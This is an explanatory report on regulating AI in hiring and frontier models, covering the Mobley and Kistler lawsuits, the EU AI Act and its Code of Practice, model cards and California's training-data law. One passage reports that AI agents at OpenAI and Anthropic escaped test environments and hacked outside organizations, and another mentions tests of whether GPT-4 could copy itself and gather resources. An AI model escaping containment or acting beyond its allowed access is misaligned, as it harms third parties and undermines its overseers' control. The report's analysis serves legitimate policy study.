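A bias audit contains the figures the rule requires. In a lawsuit, a process called discovery lets each side demand documents, data and sworn answers from the other, and a judge can order a company to comply. The applicants' lawyers can ask how Workday trained a tool, what tests it ran and what its engineers thought of the results, and they can question its staff under oath. A lawyer could also ask an employer why it considered its software exempt from New York City's law.

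Discovery in *Mobley* has already revealed which employers used the disputed Workday features, something no published audit would have shown. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday's filings divide the employers named by the applicants into 112 that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, fewer than one in five of those employers used the disputed tools, and many applicants may be blaming software that never scored them, though they had no way to know. Workday now uses this against them, arguing that for most members of the collective there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

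Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that used its tools and employers that didn't. But applicants could report this even if the tools were biased. If a biased tool reduced an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 5%, employers without the tool would reject 92 of every 100 such applications, and employers with it would reject 95. Applicants would be unlikely to notice the difference. Detecting it requires comparing offer rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

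Those rates are missing. Workday says that the data obtained in discovery contains no ages, that the applicants' expert therefore did not analyze age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. New York City's audits don't cover age either, so the disparity alleged in the most prominent claim of the country's best-known case on hiring software has not been measured in the audits or, so far, in the lawsuit. An expert could perhaps estimate ages from graduation years on résumés, with some error. California's duty to keep records would not have solved the problem, because employers can't keep records of ages they never asked for.

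Even with complete data, the applicants would face the problem with pooled figures that the pymetrics study revealed. Workday insists that its features work differently for each customer and that a court can only judge them job by job. If it is right about the variation, a single nationwide figure could hide real discrimination in some jobs, and the applicants need something close to a single nationwide figure to stay together as a group. (Mobley's complaint also mentions pymetrics, which it says Workday's tools incorporated. Workday's lawyers told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.)

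Discovery also informs the public less than publication does. Courts commonly let companies keep trade secrets and applicants' data confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence is presented at trial. Job seekers can read a published bias audit before deciding where to apply, if they can find one, but they may never see most of the evidence available to the lawyers in *Mobley*.

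### *Kistler v. Eightfold*: the right to see the file

Job applicants filed a second California lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in January 2026. They accuse another vendor of compiling reports on them without their knowledge or consent, rather than of bias. According to HR Dive, they say Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success".

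The plaintiffs argue that such a report is legally the same as a credit report or background check. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that assemble information about people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer must get the applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can dispute mistakes, and the reporting company has to investigate. The plaintiffs also rely on a similar California statute.

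If the theory succeeds, applicants would have to show that a report existed and that they did not receive the required notice and copy. That is far simpler than proving a difference in selection rates, which requires other applicants' data. But the outcome depends on whether Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports". Eightfold has said that it works with data that candidates share or its customers supply, which would make it look more like a tool for reading applications than a company that keeps files on people. A victory would give applicants a right to see and correct their scores, but a biased model could still produce those scores.

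### The federal government withdraws

In 2024, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley's effort to avoid dismissal of the case, citing its own guidance on how to measure adverse impact in hiring software. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

The change came from the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such enforcement low priority and review their existing cases. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights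 regulations for organizations that receive federal money. By then the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had withdrawn a 2024 circular that treated some hiring scores as consumer reports, which supported the theory behind *Kistler*.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private claimants can still sue and courts still have to apply the disparate-impact rule. Most of these laws require an applicant to file a complaint with the EEOC before suing, and the agency can close the file and issue a letter that permits the lawsuit. The applicant can then sue but loses a publicly funded investigator with the legal power to demand records, which is a serious loss for someone who knows only that an employer rejected them.

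The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips predicted few or no new federal cases on this theory and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. *Mobley* fits the forecast, but one large case that began under the previous administration doesn't establish a trend. The federal retreat may also weaken private cases indirectly. In the March 2026 ruling on age, Lin was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the law protects job applicants. Courts give such views weight partly because the agency has held them consistently, so a formal reversal by the EEOC would give Workday a new argument on appeal.

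### What each route asks of a rejected applicant

The routes differ in how much the applicant has to find out alone, and in what happens afterward.

| Route | What the applicant must find out first | What the applicant can do next |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's bias audits | Where the employer has posted an audit, if it has | Complain to the city; no lawsuit under this law |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Little, if the company gives proper notice | Seek human review; complain to the attorney general |
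| California and Illinois civil rights law | That software may have caused an unequal result | Complain to a state agency, then sue |
| Federal disparate impact, as in *Mobley* | Which tool scored the application, and how it treats whole groups | File with the EEOC, then sue alone or with others |
| Consumer-reporting law, as in *Kistler* | That a vendor compiled a report | Sue without proving bias |

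Applicants have to do the least under Colorado's new law, but they also depend the most on one official, whose office enforces many other laws. Discrimination lawsuits take the most effort from applicants, but they can lead to compensation or a court order to change the software, which applicants can't get under New York City's audit law.

Few people will take on such a lawsuit alone. In the earlier illustration, a biased tool reduces an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 5%. The total harm over millions of applications is enormous, but one person's loss would rarely cover the cost of a statistician. If Lin breaks up the collective and refuses the classes after the March 2027 hearing, more than 15,000 people will keep their legal rights, but most of them probably won't be able to afford to use them.

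## The European Union's AI Act: one law for both kinds of harm

Derek Mobley had to sue to learn anything about how a hiring tool treats older applicants. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will require vendors to check such tools for bias and address any they find before selling them. The act also covers large-scale disasters that general-purpose models might cause, which US states have addressed in separate statutes.

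The act has separate rules for the two harms. Hiring software counts as a "high-risk" system. The EU postponed the rules for these systems in July 2026, days before they were due to start. The most capable general-purpose models have had their own rules since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under both sets of rules, most duties fall on the "provider", the company (usually the developer) that puts a system or model on the market under its own name.

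### What a hiring tool's vendor will have to do

The act lists uses of AI that make a system high-risk, including some in education, lending, policing and border control. In employment, the list covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the rules if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Scoring applicants' résumés is almost certainly profiling, however much weight the employer gives the score. New York City employers can avoid an audit by treating the score as one factor among several, but that would not exempt a vendor in the EU.

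A vendor that still thinks its tool is exempt has to document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. The public can then see that the company has claimed an exemption, whereas an employer in New York City that makes the same decision tells nobody. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), removed the requirement that vendors summarize their reasons in the database, although national authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

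If the vendor of the résumé screener described earlier wants to sell it in France once the rules apply, the vendor must set up a risk-management process. This means identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, testing the result, and repeating these steps for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor must also check the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. A competent check should reveal that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment and that women have more of these gaps.

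The vendor then writes technical documentation describing how it built the tool, what data it used and how it tested the result, including how it measured potentially discriminatory effects. The vendor keeps this file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. The tool must also log its operation automatically, and the vendor and employer must keep the logs for at least six months. Such logs might show whether the software scored a particular applicant at all, a question that has troubled the lawyers in *Mobley*.

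Employers have fewer duties. They must follow the vendor's instructions, have trained people oversee the tool, and tell applicants it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. Private employers generally don't have to write an impact assessment.

The act sets no minimum impact ratio. If the vendor raised the screener's ratio from 0.6 to 0.75 and judged the remaining risk acceptable, it could sell the tool, and applicants would never see either number. A regulator that read the file might disagree, but would have no legal threshold to settle the question.

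Calculating a ratio by race is harder in Europe than in the United States because European employers rarely record applicants' race, and EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race, health, religion and sexual orientation. The Digital Omnibus lets vendors and employers use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be good enough. They have to delete the data afterward and may not give other parties access to it.

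The ban on sharing could make proper testing difficult, because a test needs information from both the employer, which knows whom it interviewed, and the vendor, which knows how the score works. An outside auditor might also count as another party, in which case the ban, which protects applicants' privacy, would exclude the person best placed to check the vendor's figures. The permission has applied since July 2026, so companies can start testing before the high-risk duties begin. The Omnibus states that it does not oblige employers to test.

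### Why vendors assess themselves

Before selling the tool, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For a hiring tool, the vendor does this itself, and nobody else has to approve the result. It checks its quality-management system against the act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the symbol on toys and electrical goods in Europe), and registers the tool in the EU database.

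The same self-assessment procedure covers nearly every use on the high-risk list. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies it to items 2 to 8, which include critical infrastructure, employment and the courts. Only the first item, biometrics, can require a "notified body", an organization that a national authority has approved to assess products. Even a vendor of face-recognition software can assess its own product if it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which often involves an outside assessor.

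The lawmakers explained this choice in the act's preamble, which DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, reproduces. They reasoned that professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and that the other high-risk systems posed different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase".

The shortage of competent auditors is a sensible reason for not requiring certificates in the first year. Someone who can test an elevator's brakes doesn't necessarily know how to find out whether a résumé score disadvantages women. If the EU had required certificates before enough people were competent to issue them, it would have kept good products off the market or filled the market with worthless certificates. The second outcome is plausible, since some of New York City's audits used scores from a random-number generator.

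But the argument depends on a shortage of expertise, which should ease, and it doesn't address the vendor's conflict of interest. The act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses after considering how well self-assessment has worked. Since the duties have not started, the Commission won't have evidence of how well it works for several years.

Until then, the main outside check will be national regulators, which can ask for a vendor's documentation, test the product and order the vendor to fix or withdraw it. They will also be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of New York City's DCWP, but how well they deter vendors will depend on how often regulators check the documentation.

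### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were supposed to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Union gave two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise companies and approve assessors. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) explains. For example, the act requires data that is "sufficiently representative", and a standard would tell the vendor how to check that.

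Without standards, a vendor assessing itself has to guess how much is enough, and may pay for tests that it has to repeat when the standard comes out. In a country without a working authority, there is nobody to answer its questions or catch a competitor that does nothing. Starting on time would therefore have cost careful companies the most. Discrimination by software also remains illegal during the delay. Older EU directives prohibit it, and once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

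However, an applicant who has seen only a rejection email has few facts to show. The vendor's documentation and logs are the kind of evidence that applicants need under the older directives, but governments and standards bodies missed their deadlines, and the resulting delay lets vendors go another 16 months without producing them. Some duties do not depend on a standard. An employer can tell applicants that it uses a scoring tool, and a vendor can keep logs and compare selection rates for men and women, as New York City's auditors have done since 2023. The EU could have started these simpler duties on time and postponed only the conformity assessment.

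The delay also lets more products avoid the rules altogether. The act has always exempted listed systems that were on the market before the start date, now December 2, 2027, unless the vendor later makes significant changes to the design. Under the Omnibus, selling one copy before that date exempts every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that releases a screener in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers for years without an assessment. (Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) Vendors therefore have a reason to release products early and then avoid redesigning them, even to make them fairer. Most software companies have to update their products regularly, so the exemption may matter less than it would for machinery, but much will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

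Another delay is possible. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission originally proposed to link the start date to the readiness of the standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but could arrive before the standards are ready. Colorado postponed its act once and then repealed it. The Omnibus doesn't repeal the EU's duties, and it requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. But companies that prepared for August 2026 have learned that preparing early can waste money.

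### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The rules for the most capable models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

Developers can estimate the number in advance. For a standard language model, it is roughly

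operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and falls just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 and fall above it.

The threshold is crude because it measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. Its advantage is that a company knows whether its model meets the threshold before anyone has tested the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold.

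Developers of general-purpose models, above or below the threshold, have to keep two sets of documentation. One is for regulators and describes the model's design, training, data and use of computing power. The other is for companies that build products on the model, and explains what it can and cannot do. If our résumé screener runs on somebody else's model, its vendor will need this second set to assess its own product. Developers that release their models openly are exempt from both unless the model has systemic risk. (The act also requires a public summary of the training data.)

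The developer of a model above the threshold has four more duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find faults; assess and reduce systemic risks; record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and tampering.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of systemic risk. Threats to fundamental rights overlap with the other track. The act's preamble also includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models can create, so the law does not treat discrimination only as a problem with hiring tools and similar products.

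### The Code of Practice and its outside evaluators

The act states these four duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting them. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they are meeting their duties, but the Digital Omnibus clarifies that doing so does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

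A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess systemic risks and what level of risk it would find unacceptable. For each model, it must then examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider whether the model poses other risks, including to fundamental rights. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must reduce the risk before releasing the model. It reports its reasoning and results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

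The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of the model's weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

Before release, the company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to doing its own tests. The Code allows two exceptions. A company does not need independent evaluators if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early enough and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when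 it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is useful for small updates, since repeating every test would take up evaluators' time for little benefit. But the company makes the comparison, so the exception is risky if the company underestimates what an update has changed. The second is harder to defend because qualified evaluators are scarce, the company judges who is qualified, and failing to find one need not delay the release. However, under a strict requirement, a shortage of evaluators could block every new model, and companies might not have signed a code with such a requirement.

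After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where one exists, again unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This is better access than most outside testers have had. But the evaluators don't judge whether the company has followed the Code or the act, and neither document requires a third-party audit of a frontier developer. The public may also see little of the results, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

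Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is the best-known company that refused. It still has to obey the act, and the Commission has said that non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

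### What the Commission can do

The Commission waited a year between the start of the general-purpose rules and the start of its power to enforce them. Christoph, a technology-governance researcher, describes three powers that it gained in August 2026:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code.
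- It can order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and in the worst case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information. If a company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

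These powers don't yet reach every model, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission also needs staff who can use the powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees were working on AI safety before enforcement began. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

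A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission has also opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations. The channel is especially useful for reporting problems inside a developer, which applicants and customers would never see.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

By early September 2026, the Commission had already used its new powers to ask some unnamed developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the topics were security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments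 the models can't break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

That question had become urgent over the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organizations. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarizes.

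On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission opens the investigations, it will still have to establish that the companies broke the act.

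The AI Act may not cover models that escape from a test, because it does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question about two incidents that happened during testing. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such escapes. According to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by Stanciuc, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

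The companies have the simplest argument, since the exemption uses the word "testing". The exemption excludes testing in "real world conditions", and the agents did hack real organizations. But the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment by accident doesn't fit that description well.

The Commission's better argument comes from the developers' duties. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, and the preamble says they should do this particularly before a model first goes on the market, and should manage its risks throughout its life. These duties would mean little if everything before release were exempt. On this reading, companies are free to experiment, but a developer that sells a model in the EU must answer for how it assessed and contained that model beforehand.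 If a model was already on sale when it escaped, the company can't rely on an exemption for work done before release.

A broad exemption would leave a serious gap. Developers test models with few or no safeguards before release, so some of the most dangerous moments come before the product is on sale. A model that a company uses only internally might never come under the act. But a very narrow exemption could discourage companies from testing for dangerous capabilities, or from disclosing what went wrong in those tests, which is how the public learned of both incidents. The Commission could reduce that risk by punishing poor containment rather than the testing itself. If it fines either company, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide what the exemption covers, which could take years.

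### How much the two tracks share

The two tracks share a basic design from product-safety law. The developer looks for risks, reduces them, keeps records for the authorities and reports serious incidents. In practice, the two harms are still treated differently.

| | Hiring tools | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | The tool's vendor, with some on the employer | The model's developer |
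| First assessment | By the vendor | By the developer, plus outside evaluators if it signed the Code and no exception applies |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Highest fine for breaking these duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Enforceable in December 2026 | No | Yes, except for some older models |

Both tracks apply when a vendor builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model. The act entitles the vendor to some of the information it needs from the model's developer. This is an advantage of having one law, because a vendor can't properly assess its product without knowing the model's weaknesses.

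The arrangement works less well when an employer skips the vendor and tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants. Because this is a high-risk use, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a vendor. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documentation and technical access. But under the Digital Omnibus, the maker owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave an employer with legal duties that it can't fulfill. Many small employers probably won't realize they have these duties.

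Supervision is also split oddly between the AI Office and national authorities. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. If a start-up sold a similar tool built on the same model, a national authority would normally supervise the tool. The Omnibus lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff when checking a system the office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. The act's list of powers over the underlying models includes no similar right of entry. To oversee the security of a frontier model's weights, the AI Office has to rely on requests for information, access to the model and orders to the developer, even though a visit might reveal more than a document.

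People who work on discrimination had reason to worry that a law covering both harms would favor catastrophic risk, and only the rules on catastrophic risk started on time. Practical difficulty is a more likely explanation than a lack of interest in discrimination. A few large companies develop the models above the threshold, one regulator supervises them, and the Code took the place of technical standards. The high-risk rules cover far more companies and need working authorities in 27 countries, so they would probably have been late even in a separate law. The worry is more justified for the AI Office, which now has to supervise chatbots and other systems as well as models, with the same small staff.

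Part of the act already protects job applicants. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. Vendors can't sell software meant to detect enthusiasm in video interviews, however well it scores in a bias audit.

The AI Office could also use its powers over general-purpose models against discrimination without waiting for December 2027. If many vendors build résumé screeners on one model that rates women lower, the same applicants will lose out at many employers, and the harm could be large enough to count as a systemic risk. The AI Office could ask the model's developer whether it has checked for this bias. A developer following the Code might not have, since bias is not one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. The topics Virkkunen listed in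 October did not include it either.

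## Model cards, training-data summaries and the limits on compelled speech

If the AI Office asked a developer whether it had checked a model for bias, the developer would probably consult its model documentation. Researchers proposed such records in 2018, partly to expose discrimination, and developers adopted them voluntarily. The EU and California have since made some documentation compulsory. The developer xAI is asking a federal appeals court to stop California from making it publish information about its training data.

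### From datasheets to system cards

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, giving its test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the creators of datasets do the same. A datasheet explains why someone made the dataset, who paid for it and how they collected it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the other questions a datasheet covers, such as whether data about people came from those people or from third parties, and whether it identifies groups by gender or race. The vendor of a résumé screener could learn from a good datasheet that the training data came from a company that had hired almost no women.

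In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar record for trained models. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a model card has nine sections that cover topics such as the model's version, its training data, how the developer measured its performance, and the risks the developer foresaw. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) explains that Mitchell and colleagues wanted the card to fit on a page or two and to report performance separately for each group and for combinations of groups.

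They put group results at the center because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of the people it assesses and 68% of the time for the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%.

A buyer who sees only the 95% figure has no reason to worry. Results for combinations of sex and ethnicity matter for the same reason. In New York City's sample audit, women as a whole did well, but Hispanic women did not.

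The two model cards in the original proposal described a program that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored online comments for toxicity. Each program did a single task, so its developer could count errors for each group. A general-purpose model may write software, rank applicants or explain how to grow a pathogen, and a card of one or two pages cannot cover all of that. Developers began to publish much longer system cards and added tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, discussed stereotypes and unequal treatment of groups. It also described tests of whether the model could help people make weapons, and an outside organization's attempt to test whether it could copy itself and gather resources on its own.

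The bias results in a system card can't replace a bias audit. They usually come from prepared questions, so a good score doesn't show what impact ratio an employer would get by using the model on its own applicants.

### What the transparency index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, giving one point for each of 100 indicators that a company disclosed in enough detail. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including tests of its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what effects it has. Seven companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

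The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but have little to gain from a very good one.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025, partly because the scoring changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several of them. Some of the drop also reflects less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%.

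The index does not measure whether a disclosure is true. A developer could earn the point for evaluating risks by publishing either an alarming test result or a false, reassuring one. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used is worth as much as naming the outsiders who tested the model before release. Earlier editions separated tests for unintentional harms such as bias from tests for malicious use. The 2025 edition combined them, so a company's score no longer shows whether it published any bias results.

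No company in the index adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. This matters for both discrimination and catastrophic risk, because a model trained on the test questions may give the expected answers without having the fairness or ability the test is meant to measure.

### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 made training-data summaries compulsory on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that developers have made available to Californians since 2022. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the text, which requires a "high-level summary" of the training data on 12 topics. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, give their approximate size and explain how they serve the system's purpose. It must disclose whether the datasets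 include copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. It must also report when it collected the data, whether it cleaned them and why. The law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or federal defense.

Legislators weakened the bill in response to objections about trade secrets and vague terms. They replaced "a description" of the data with the high-level summary and accepted ranges instead of exact numbers (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). One supporter, the California Labor Federation, had hoped to expose bias in systems that evaluate workers. But none of the 12 topics requires developers to report whether the data identifies groups by gender or race, as a datasheet does.

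Developers have complied with summaries of very different lengths. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists four broad sources: public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size of the datasets only as "trillions of tokens", which could mean two trillion or two hundred trillion. (OpenAI also publishes single-model summaries for the EU, such as its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).) Google posted a similarly brief statement covering products from Search to YouTube. Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three, but concluded that none was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

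The short versions may become the norm. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thought many smaller developers had been waiting for the large ones to publish and would probably base their own summaries on theirs. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on a particular drawing may learn roughly where the data came from and when xAI collected it, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

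Developers have little reason to write more detailed training-data summaries. AB 2013 contains no penalty, so the attorney general would have to sue under California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A candid summary could help a copyright owner win much more than that. Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. New York City employers face a similar choice about publishing their bias audits.

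Outsiders would also struggle to catch a false summary. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, so questioning the model cannot establish that a text was absent from its training data. Only someone with access to the data could check properly. Food labels are much easier to check, yet when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up verifying labels this way.

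Even a true and complete summary would not reveal whether a model is biased. A developer can train on data that underrepresents women and correct for this by giving their records more weight, and a model trained on balanced data can still treat women worse, so Shen and colleagues consider representative data neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. The summary might be more useful on catastrophic risk, where a developer could report that it removed instructions for growing pathogens. But the law only requires developers to state why they cleaned the data, not to show that the cleaning worked.

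### xAI's challenge and the three levels of review

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and posted a brief summary of its own the next day. It argued that fuller compliance would reveal trade secrets, which would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also called the law too vague and said that it violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

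The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it, but courts allow governments to require a great deal of commercial information, such as the ingredients of food. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that those clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, courts review a required statement lightly if it is purely factual and uncontroversial. They review other requirements more strictly, and the level of review may decide the outcome of xAI's case.

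| Level of review | What the state must show | Who favors it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | The trial judge, on the early evidence |
| Light | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure, reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome | California, on appeal |

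On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified anything distinctive about its own. He also found the vagueness claim premature, noting that xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, throughout its complaint without difficulty.

The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between competing products, and so applied intermediate review. Bernal found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could evaluate a model from facts about its training data. But it was unclear whether the law demanded more than it needed to. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood of success required to suspend the law (ruling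 quoted in MLex, 2026).

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that xAI will find it hard to argue that the law exposes trade secrets if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's. But a summary that general tells consumers very little, and under intermediate review the state has to show that the law actually informs them. Demanding more detail would therefore strengthen the state's defense against the compelled-speech claim but weaken its defense against the trade-secret claim.

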